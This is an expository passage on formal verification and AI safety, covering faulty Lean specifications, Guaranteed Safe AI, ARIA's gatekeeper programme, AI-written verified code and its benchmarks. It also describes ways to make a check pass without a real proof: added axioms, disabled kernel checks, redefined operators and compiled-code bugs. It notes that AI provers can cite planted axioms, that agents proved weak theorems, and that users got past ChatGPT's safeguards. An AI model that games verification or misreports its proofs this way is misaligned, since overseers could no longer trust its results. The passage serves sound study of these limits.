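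Harmlessness also lacks a formal statement. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so a formal definition would need a very detailed model of it. One could instead require that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

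One compromise is to write the specification in logic but define harm by a trained network's score. A kernel could then certify that every output of a chatbot scores below 0.1. This theorem would remain true even if the network gave low scores to a whole class of dangerous advice.

### Faulty statements that every kernel accepts

A property that has an exact formal statement can still end up with the wrong one. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a small example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

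∀ a, b, c, n ∈ ℕ. n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

A Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't require a, b and c to be positive is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the definition because it is well-formed, but no one can prove the statement. Its negation is easy to prove, and a careless reader could mistake that proof for a refutation of Fermat's Last Theorem.

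A similar mistake appeared in August 2026 in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026), which covers conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Antti Karttunen pointed out on a mailing list that one claimed disproof was certainly wrong because the AI had confused two sequences. Tom Adamczewski replied that the paper lists this risk as a limitation, since the AI systems only try to prove the formal statement they are given.

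Mistakes that make a statement too strong often come to light because the proof fails. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it is easier to prove than the intended one. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built such a statement on purpose from the Goldbach conjecture, a famous open problem. The part of the conjecture he used says that for every even n ≥ 6 there are odd primes p and q with p + q = n. He replaced this equation with

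(p + q) − n = 0.

For integers, the equations p + q = n and p + q − n = 0 are equivalent. But Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the second equation means only that p + q is at most n. The primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every n ≥ 6.

Karazoupis submitted the proof to Comparator Live, an online checking service for Lean, where it passed all six kernel checks. The proof used Lean's normal definitions of primes and subtraction and added no axioms. He then tested the pair 3 and 3 on 999,998 even numbers and found that it gave the correct sum only for 6. The theorem is true as written, so the kernels were right to accept the proof, and adding another kernel would not have changed the result.

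Lean users have known this trick since at least 2020, when Bhavik Mehta explained in a forum thread started by Ericson (2020) that he had created a Goldbach exercise on a programming website as a joke about checking the statement one is trying to prove.

Sometimes the formal statement is correct but is not the paper's main claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 results with such code and finds that in around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.

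An expert can usually compare a short formal statement with its informal version in a few minutes. Other statements depend on definitions that are not yet in Mathlib. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of additional code. The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the important ones. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If one group were defined incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. A proof would not reveal a definition that is too broad, because a list with extra groups gives a weaker theorem that is still true.

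A better safeguard is to compare the statement with one that other people have already examined. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a program confirmed the AI's statement of the theorem matched the one in Mathlib. New controllers and programs rarely have such a reference statement. Their developers can test the specification on concrete cases, as Karazoupis did with the number 20, or use a prover to derive consequences that should follow from it.

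### Limits of automatic translation

AI systems now do much of the translation from ordinary language into Lean. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) separates two difficulties. The translation may be wrong, as when "x is positive" becomes x < 0, and a better translator can avoid this. The original sentence may also have several correct translations, in which case only its author can settle which one was meant. For example, "the list is in increasing order" may or may not allow two equal neighbors.

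Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that faithful translation cannot be automated in general. One of their examples is a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1, which incorrectly factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked ChatGPT to write this proof in Lean, it produced a correct proof with the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's acceptance of the new proof therefore does not show that the original was correct.

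Bastounis and colleagues found larger differences between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. To bound m derivatives of a certain function, a lemma in the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. In another place, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues argue that readers who want to learn from the paper why the theorem is true cannot rely on Lean to have checked the paper's argument. They accept that the Lean code establishes the final theorem, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong.

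The impossibility result concerns a textbook that lists polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂, … with integer coefficients. For some number e, the book defines n_e as the smallest natural number n for which

p_e(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k. It then sets r_e = 1/(n_e + 1) and remarks that (r_e + 1)² = r_e² + 2r_e + 1. The remark is trivial if r_e exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, there is no n_e, and the sentence is about nothing.

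Bastounis and colleagues prove that for k ≥ 9, no algorithm can determine for every e whether n_e exists. The proof encodes computer programs as polynomial equations. For a chosen program, p_e can be constructed so that the equation has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. Then n_e exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. This is harder to decide than the halting problem, which concerns one input at a time. More complicated definitions give still harder problems, with no upper limit on difficulty.

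A translator can ignore the problem in Lean. If the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so n_e does not exist. Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 for the empty set, much as Lean defines 1/0 as 0. A translation that uses this function gives n_e = 0 and r_e = 1, and Lean accepts the proof.

The result rules out a translator that, for every text of this kind, gives either a faithful translation or a correct report that none exists. It does not rule out a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know", and it does not show that people would do better, since the textbook's author may not know whether n_e exists either. In this example, one can also write the assumption into the theorem, as "if n is the smallest number with this property, then …". Lean can prove that version for every e, and a reader can see what it assumes.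 Engineering specifications, such as the requirement that a car stay within 3 units of the middle of the road, rarely depend on such undecidable questions.

The translation errors that people find are more ordinary. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 checked declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. For one book, Meta's paper reported that the AI had formalized 56% of the target statements, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Bastounis and colleagues connect this failure to their theorem, because the AI could not know when to refuse to translate. However, the theorem also applies to the users, who found the errors by reading the code. In practice, the more serious limit is how much code people have time to read.

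### The case for Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to base the safety of advanced AI on proofs despite these difficulties. Dalrymple, Skalse and their 15 co-authors, who include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, call this family of approaches Guaranteed Safe AI. Their argument, with one premise that they leave mostly implicit, is roughly this:

1. Testing alone cannot give enough confidence in a powerful AI system.
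2. People can build a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, that is accurate enough for the purpose.
3. They can write a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model.
4. A verifier can prove that the system meets the specification in the model, or at least prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation.
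5. Developers will let powerful AI act only after it has passed such a check.

If all five hold, society can demand from AI developers the kind of safety case it already demands from the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants. In the small example of the crosswind car, the world model is the equations for wind, position and sensor error, the specification is that the car stays on the road, and the verifier is Marabou together with a proof assistant.

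Dalrymple and colleagues support the premise about testing with the example of ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluated it for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The published objections mostly concern the other premises.

### Objections to the world model

Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Their guarantee covered software errors but not a defective transistor or the physics of the landing. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

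Biology is much harder to model than a landing. One proposed use of Guaranteed Safe AI is to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless before a machine produces it. Dickson compares this task with a 2022 simulation that covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to cause harm. Simulating the body would also require data on its initial state. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, estimates that such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

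*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, it may state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. A proof then has to cover every value the model allows. The crosswind model, for instance, limits how much the wind can change at each step but does not predict the change. The difficulty is finding limits that are wide enough to be true and narrow enough for a useful proof. Engineers can measure the wind to set limits for a car, but the only justifiable limits for an unknown virus may be too wide to rule out the patient's death.

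Another reply is to choose a narrower property. One comment on Dickson's essay notes that Dalrymple and colleagues also propose DNA machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the developers supply a list of forbidden sequences, this property can be stated formally and exactly without simulating a human body. Proving it would not protect against dangerous sequences missing from the list.

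Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000 steps. A controller that acts ten times per second completes 1,000 steps in less than two minutes. To keep 99% over a million steps, ε would have to be about one in a hundred million. Somebody has to estimate ε from data, and the kernel cannot check that estimate.

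Both documents also recommend a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a simpler backup system when they disagree. The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor tests that condition. This answers a critic who, in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, objects that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The monitor helps only if it detects the error early enough for the backup to act, which is plausible for a car but less so for a released virus.

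Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This shows at most that good predictions are possible, not that people can inspect the model or prove limits on its errors. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe to use, because errors can also enter through memory, planning or feedback. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic one that a verifier can analyze. It cites work in which researchers measured the error between such models, but presents the combination as a vision for future systems.

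### Objections to the specification

Critics doubt that anyone can specify the risks that matter most. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how one would specify that an AI does not exploit human psychology. Dickson asks the same about misinformation, where it isn't clear whose mind the world model would have to include.

Dalrymple and colleagues agree that this is hard. They grade specifications on a scale from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a specification of everything people might want in every situation. Hand-written rules for narrow properties are at level 3, and they consider these rules already useful. They also suggest conservative rules, which forbid more than necessary. For instance, a rule that an AI may not send any messages to people would prevent manipulation without defining it, but it would rule out a chatbot. AI systems could help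 by proposing specifications and by finding cases in which two candidate specifications give different answers.

Their other reply is that most approaches to AI safety need some formal target, so the difficulty is not specific to proofs. This is only partly true. Developers who train a chatbot on human ratings also optimize a proxy, but they can keep asking people to judge new outputs and correct the proxy when it fails. Checking a proof again does not correct a flaw in its specification.

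### The verifier and Rice's theorem

Critics of proof-based safety sometimes cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs compute, not of how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has the property.

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program will ever open a certain valve. Given any program P that has no access to the valve, one can write a program Q that runs P and then opens the valve. Q opens the valve exactly when P halts, so such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

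Like Bastounis and colleagues' result, this rules out a procedure that answers correctly in every case. It does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. For example, there is a very short proof that a program that only prints 0 never opens the valve. A verifier that accepts a program if it finds a safety proof and rejects it otherwise never approves an unsafe program, although it rejects some safe ones. Developers can then write their programs so that a proof is easy to find.

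No sound proof system can prove the safety of every safe program. If one could, it would be possible to decide whether any program is safe by running it while searching through all possible proofs, until either the valve opened or a proof of safety turned up. Rice's theorem rules out such a procedure. Gödel's completeness theorem does not guarantee that every true safety property has a proof, though advocates of proof-based safety sometimes cite it for this. It covers only statements that are true in every structure satisfying the axioms, and a true statement about a program need not be one of them.

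Properties of a fixed network in 32-bit arithmetic are decidable, so the obstacle to proving them is the length of the search or the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over most of the work of finding proofs, and the long formal proofs of 2026 support that expectation for mathematics. Dickson predicted that AI would come too late to help much with building formal models of the world. Proofs in mathematics do not show whether that prediction is right.

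Dickson also objects that advocates promise a 0% failure rate. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a verifier may instead prove, for example, that failure has a probability of at most 1% in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition explicitly allows such bounds.

Tegmark suggests avoiding the verification of large networks. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes a small network that had learned to add numbers. An automatic tool extracted the network's algorithm as a Python program, and his team then proved in the verification language Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly. The theorem covers only the extracted program, so the developers have to use it in place of the network. This works for addition because people know what a correct sum is, but a program extracted from a chatbot would still need a specification.

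Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have also proposed extending such proofs to hardware, with chips and sensors that provably meet their specifications and reveal tampering. Tegmark argues that the law should forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as it forbids the sale of drugs without them. Without such a law, the assumption that developers will accept these checks is doubtful. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but he considers it no substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. He expects developers who restrict themselves to verified tools to lose to competitors with general-purpose AI.

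### Safeguarded AI

The largest practical attempt is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program that Dalrymple originally directed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to limit the risks of other AI agents. The goal was to provide guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

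In late 2025 ARIA canceled the machine-learning part of the program. The program's leadership explained in an interview with ARIA (2025) that many of the capabilities this part was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon anyway. Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan of May 2026, reports that the £18 million set aside for machine learning went to software tools for modeling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the original plan wrongly assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that combine software with physical processes.

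These reasons mainly concern the premise that developers will accept a gatekeeper, and they don't show that world models or specifications are impossible. The program's new focus is cybersecurity, where both are easier to write. The world model can often be the defined behavior of a programming language and a processor, and the specification can be that no input lets a program read memory it should not read. Ammann points to an earlier American program in which formally verified components, including the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. The current program runs until the end of 2027. According to its plan, as AI finds more of the proofs, people will mainly have to check the assumptions and specifications.

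## Programs written by AI and proved correct

Programmers build software from functions that each have a describable purpose, and a proof can deal with them one at a time. The weights of a trained network have no such purposes. Gross and colleagues could shorten their accuracy proofs only after reverse-engineering their small networks, whereas a program's structure is already in its source code. AI systems now write programs together with their proofs. The usefulness of such a proof depends on what the theorem states and whether it applies to the software people run.

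### A sorting function

Insertion sort puts the elements of a list into place one at a time. It consists of two functions, where x # xs is again the list xs with x in front:

insert x [] = [x]
insert x (y # ys) = x # y # ys if x ≤ y, otherwise y # insert x ys

sort [] = []
sort (x # xs) = insert x (sort xs)

The specification has two parts:

1. The output is in order, so no element is larger than the next one.
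2. The output has the same elements as the input, so every value occurs equally often in both.

The proof of the first part follows the structure of the code. It starts by proving, by induction on the list, that if ys is in order, so is insert x ys. Inserting x into the empty list gives [x], which is in order. If the list begins with y and x ≤ y, then x goes in front and the result is in order. Otherwise y stays in front, and the rest is in order by the induction hypothesis. The rest begins with either x or the old second element, and neither is smaller than y. A second induction applies this lemma once per element to show that the sorting function's output is in order. The proof that the elements stay the same has the same two steps.

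The specification of a sorting function must require that the output is in order and that it contains the same values as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second requirement, a function that returns [] for every input meets the specification, and its proof is one line long. Requiring the output to have the same length as the input doesn't help much, because the function could return a list of zeros, which is also in order. If the specification requires the same values but doesn't count them, the function may turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3], and a bank that sorted its payments this way would lose one of two equal payments.

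For lists of numbers, the two parts together determine the output completely, but they do not limit the running time. Insertion sort needs about 250 billion comparisons for a million numbers in random order, while faster methods need about 20 million.

### Invariants that AI finds

Loops usually require an invariant, and language models can now often find one. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, give the example of a Rust function that reverses the digits of a number. Its loop keeps the remaining digits and the result so far, and in each round moves one digit across:

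(123, 0) → (12, 3) → (1, 32) → (0, 321).

The invariant is that finishing the reversal from the current pair always gives the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 took roughly two minutes to find it and write the proof, which is about 150 lines of Lean. A human-reviewed proof of the same function uses nearly the same invariant, but the model had not seen that proof.

Proving programs correct used to take a lot of work. The team behind the operating-system kernel seL4 spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming, according to ImperialViolet's blog post *We have proof automation now* (2026). The post describes a Lean program for unpacking files in the Zstandard format. One of its functions builds a decoding table from a list of probabilities. A theorem about this function guarantees, among other things, that every decoding step leads to a valid table entry. The theorem covers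 every list of probabilities for which the function returns a table, while the format's documentation provides three sample tables for testing. Several language models could prove the theorem in about 20 minutes, after changing the code to make the proof easier. A function that never returned a table would also satisfy the theorem, so the sample tables are still useful as tests.

### The lean-zip library

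The best-known test of AI-written verified software is lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organization that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib to Lean with little human guidance. A talk summary by AI Engineer (2026) puts the work at about a week and 32,000 lines of proof. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, presented the result in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). The main theorem is that, for every compression level,

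decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

if the data is smaller than 1 GiB. De Moura explains the limit as a by-product of the proof, which relies on a step counter that must not run out. In later slides from Lean's developers, the caller chooses a maximum output size instead.

Two functions that return their input unchanged also satisfy this equation. For lean-zip, zlib's own test suite and other theorems about the compression method rule this out. A more serious gap is that the equation covers only files that lean-zip's compressor produces, but an attacker can send any file.

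*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing lean-zip, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. Its author first removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent running the attack would not see that the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, with tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 attack files modeled on known weaknesses of zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found two bugs.

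The first bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. It computes this sum modulo 2⁶⁴, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the result wraps around to 23. The runtime then reads file data into a space that is far too small and overwrites adjacent memory, an error called a heap overflow. A 156-byte ZIP file with a declared content size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes is enough to cause it. The bug affected every version of Lean up to April 2026.

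The second bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files and was not covered by any theorem. If a small file's header lists contents of several exabytes, the parser requests that much memory and the program crashes. An attacker could use this in a denial-of-service attack to shut down a service that unpacks uploaded files.

The post leans toward calling the outcome a success within the limits of the proofs, because neither bug contradicts a theorem. It compares this to CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, where random testing found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimizations. One can also see the outcome as a failure of verification, because de Moura had written that AI can convert production software "to a verified form today", and users of a verified library do not expect a 156-byte file to crash it.

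The theorems held up, but they explain only part of the clean result. Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs with no proofs. The fuzzers also looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so they were a weak test of whether decompression returns the right data. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) reports multiple findings in ordinary zlib, which is written in C, but that separate campaign used different methods, so the results are not directly comparable.

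Both attacks on lean-zip depended on the parser not comparing the claimed size with the file's actual size. A theorem requiring that check would have exposed the mistake, but it would not have removed the bug in the runtime, which other Lean programs could still trigger. After a heap overflow, even a proved function may return wrong results, because the overflow may have changed its data in memory. In September 2026, Ilunga's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described another bug in Lean's low-level code, in a function that cuts up strings.

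### Proofs about a copy of CPython

Because lean-zip is written in Lean, its theorems refer directly to its source code. Most software is written in other languages, so proofs about it require a model of the program inside the proof assistant. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate parts of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean line by line.

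An agent first copies a CPython function into Lean, including its error messages and edge cases. It then runs the copy and real Python side by side on at least 50,000 difficult inputs, and proves a theorem about the copy. A second agent then looks for faults in the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed this review, about 16% of CPython. The project had 613,318 lines of Lean, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas. It had also produced 418 bug reports about Python, about 55 of which describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

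One of the copied functions calculates how many numbers a range contains. For the range from 0 up to but not including 10 in steps of 3, it computes 1 + (10 − 1 − 0)/3 = 4, which counts 0, 3, 6 and 9. The copy also reproduces how C's integers wrap around when they get too large. A theorem that any result the function returns is at least zero would be weak, because it would also hold for a version that always crashes or one that is off by one when counting down. The theorem that the function always returns the right count rules out both.

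In the project's first attempt, the agents proved many theorems of the weak kind, and fewer than half of the functions checked later passed review. Reviewers now check whether a broken version of the function could satisfy each theorem. In one file, they accepted none of 142 functions in the first round and 135 in the fifth.

The kernel checks that the theorems follow from the copy of the C code, but only tests check that the copy matches the real code. A function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, so 50,000 tests cover a negligible share of them. Andrews and Zhang therefore also test the proved statements against real Python, and they found several that were false for it despite having valid proofs. In the copy of a JSON encoder, for example, requests for memory always succeed.

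### Translated source code and compiled code

For Rust, Aeneas can produce the model automatically. Rust's ownership rules prevent other parts of a program from touching a value while one part is changing it, so Aeneas can turn a change in memory into a function that takes the old value and returns the new one. It also makes every possible overflow an explicit failure that the proof has to exclude. Serbanuta and colleagues ran their translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched the Rust original. A mistake in Aeneas could still affect the results on untested inputs.

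Aeneas does not support every feature of Rust. In *Verifying Linux's Rust Code*, Klaus (2026) studied the part of Android's Binder driver that reads data from apps. The original code uses a union, a piece of memory that a program can interpret in several ways. Klaus replaced it with an array of 40 bytes and added checks that stop compilation if the positions and sizes of the fields differ from those in the real kernel. Lean then accepted a proof that, for any input, the modified code returns either a valid object or an error and never panics. The theorem depends on one extra axiom about sizes in memory and covers only this fragment of the driver.

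Proofs about compiled code do not require copying or translating the source. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes such proofs, which Claude produced for 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests and proved that the tested code never crashes or misuses memory. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover all inputs under 64 MB, but only for 239 entry points and a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A version compiled for a different processor would need its own proof.

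The no-crash proofs do not establish that a program's output is right. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib agrees with the published format. It gives the total size of the no-crash proofs as about 180 million lines of Rocq.

### Benchmark results

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark uses "vericoding" for a process where a person writes a formal specification and an AI writes both the code and the proof. Several benchmarks test all or part of this process. Scores are highest when the code and specification are given and the AI writes only the proof.

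| Benchmark | What the AI writes | First published best | Best result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | Proof | 4.9% of 189 tasks | All 189 proved or refuted |
| VeriContest | Proof | 14% of problems at the first attempt | All 1,325 theorems for 1,007 problems |
| CLEVER | Specification, code and proof | 1 of 161 tasks | 59 of 161 tasks |

Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* and Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues' *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) each report a system that reached 100% on Verina. Ganguly and colleagues' total includes refutations, which are proofs that the given code does not meet the given specification. In Harmonic's earlier *Aristotle Learns to Code*, an AI proved 160 of the 189 tasks and refuted 23 of the other 29, showing that those 23 could not be proved.

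In the original VeriContest test, the best model wrote correct code for 92% of the problems, correct specifications for 48% and accepted proofs for 14%. It completed all three steps for only 5%. A few months later, Serbanuta and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove every theorem in Lean, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof. Part of the improvement comes from the change of method, because the original test allowed only one attempt and used a different proof tool.

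Proofs about longer or messier code are still harder. Ganguly and colleagues built a new test from Rust programs translated with Aeneas. Their system, which had solved all of Verina, proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements sampled from this test, within 30 minutes each.

The CLEVER benchmark gives an AI a description in English. The AI writes a formal specification, proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification, then writes a program and proves that it meets the reference. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports faults in 80 of the 161 references, and the CLEVER team accepted all of these findings. In 15 references, the mistake was to write "and" instead of "implies". For instance, "if the list is not empty, the output is its maximum" becomes "the list is not empty and the output is its maximum", which no program can satisfy for an empty list.

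Claude Opus 4.6 failed to prove programs correct against CLEVER's reference specifications on 57 tasks, and it attributed 42 of these failures (74%) to a faulty specification. It succeeded on another 34 tasks with faulty reference specifications, so the results did not reveal those mistakes. Claude completed 96.2% of the 157 feasible tasks using specifications that it had written itself and that AI reviewers considered reasonable readings of the description.

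Faulty specifications also limit what researchers can learn from the vericoding benchmark, a collection of 12,504 specifications for three verification languages. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) leaves out six of the benchmark's Lean subsets because of problems with their specifications and runs new tests only on three others. In the benchmark's original tests, nine language models together solved between 12.9% and 44.2% of the tasks in those three subsets.

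AI systems that choose their own theorems tend to omit most of what a careful specification would include. In *VeriBench*, the theorems written by three leading coding agents covered at most 11% of those in the reference solutions.

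## Axioms, compiled code and tampering around a sound kernel

The bugs that fuzzing found in lean-zip were in code that no theorem covered. Lean can also display a theorem as proved when no valid proof of it exists, even if the kernel works correctly. The proof may rest on a false axiom or on a wrong result from compiled code, or it may never have reached the kernel.

### What the axiom report shows

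Lean's editor shows a blue double check mark beside each theorem the kernel has accepted. According to the Lean Language Reference, the mark appears even if the theorem depends on a lemma with an unfinished proof. Users can write `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof. Until they replace it, Lean accepts the statement using the axiom `sorryAx`, which can prove anything.

For a finished proof in ordinary mathematics, `#print axioms` lists at most Lean's three standard axioms. If the list includes `sorryAx`, some part of the proof is missing. Most other names are assumptions an author added. These can be legitimate, as when Vehicle records a network verifier's result as an axiom, but the theorem is then only as reliable as the assumption.

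Added axioms can also spoil a test of AI provers, because a prover can "solve" a problem stated as an axiom by citing that axiom. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched five benchmarks for this and other defects. In ProverBench, a set of 325 problems from DeepSeek, their program reported 199 uses of axioms or placeholders. They recommend Lean's keyword `proof_wanted` for unsolved problems, because Lean checks that the statement is well-formed but does not let any proof use it.

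The axiom report does not catch everything. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny wrote several tiny Lean files that appear to prove 2 + 2 = 5 and ran the usual checks on them, including one that replays the stored proofs through the kernel.

| How the file gets 2 + 2 = 5 | Lean's build | Axiom report | Replay through the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds it as an axiom | Passes | Lists the axiom | Accepts |
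| Uses a placeholder | Passes with a warning | Lists `sorryAx` | Accepts |
| Turns off the kernel check | Passes | Lists nothing | Rejects |
| Gives the plus sign another meaning | Passes | Lists nothing | Accepts |

The replay accepts the first two files because using an axiom doesn't break any rule of the logic. For the third file, Sonny used a debugging option that makes Lean store a theorem without sending it to the kernel. The axiom report is empty because the fake proof cites no axiom. The theorem in the last file is true under the file's own definition of addition, so only a reader can object to it.

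### When the list changes

The list of axioms a theorem depends on can change even if nobody edits the proof. *The Footprint Moved*, an article on Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI models, shows this with a one-line theorem about even numbers. Lean 4.35.0 lists two axioms for it, and Lean 4.36.0 also lists the axiom of choice. The proof uses a basic fact about equality of natural numbers, which Lean looks up automatically. The newer release dropped the version of this fact that Lean previously found, so Lean finds another version, whose proof uses choice.

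Eight theorems listed on the site as not needing the axiom of choice changed in this way. The theorems still hold, because choice is one of the standard axioms. But a published list of axioms is reproducible only if the Lean version that produced it is also given.

The article also warns that a newer command, `lake check`, prints a single list of axioms for a whole project and includes those used in Lean's own basic library. For a project whose only theorem needs no axioms, it still listed all three standard ones.

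### What compiled evaluation adds

Lean's `native_decide` tactic uses compiled evaluation. To prove that 97 is prime, for instance, Lean compiles the prime-testing program `check` to machine code, runs it on 97 and, if the result is true, adds the axiom

check(97) = true.

The kernel still checks everything else, but it accepts this equation without a proof.

Anyone who relies on a theorem proved by compiled evaluation has to trust Lean's compiler and runtime, and also any code substituted for a definition. Lean lets an author attach a faster implementation to a definition. The compiler then uses this implementation while the kernel uses the definition, and nobody has to prove that the two agree. If they disagree on even one input, the kernel can prove that the result is one value and compiled evaluation can prove that it is another, and any statement follows from this contradiction.

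A certificate checker for neural networks has the same form as `check`, but the kernel may take far too long to run its calculation for each network, which makes compiled evaluation tempting.

Relying on compiled code can be reasonable. Lean's `bv_decide` tactic proves statements about fixed-width integers, such as those in a quantized network. It passes the problem to an outside solver, and compiled Lean code checks the solver's certificate. A bug in the solver cannot produce a false theorem, although a bug in Lean's compiler could. The Lean Language Reference describes this use as generally trustworthy, because the compiled code is fixed and the Lean developers have vetted it. The risk is much greater if whoever writes the proof can also choose the code that runs. Mathlib does not allow `native_decide`.

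In February 2026, Lean's developers changed how these proofs appear in the axiom report. Before that, the kernel itself called the compiled code, and the report listed a general axiom named `Lean.trustCompiler`. The tactic now runs the calculation and adds a separate axiom for each result, as the Lean developer Joachim Breitner explained in *Heads up* (2026). Each axiom's name contains "native" and the name of the theorem that introduced it, so a reader can see which calculation the proof takes on trust. A script that searches reports for the old name will miss proofs made with newer releases, but one that permits only the three standard axioms will catch both kinds.

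### The string-slicing bug

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed how to prove Fermat's Last Theorem from a small disagreement between a low-level Lean function's definition and its compiled code. The function cuts a piece out of a string. According to its definition, it should return an empty string if a program asks for one byte at a position far beyond the end of the string. The compiled version returned the whole string instead.

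The piece is empty under ordinary evaluation but contains text under compiled evaluation. Together, these results imply that an empty string equals a nonempty one, and the fake proof derives Fermat's theorem from that. Lean 4.33.1 displayed its check marks beside the result.

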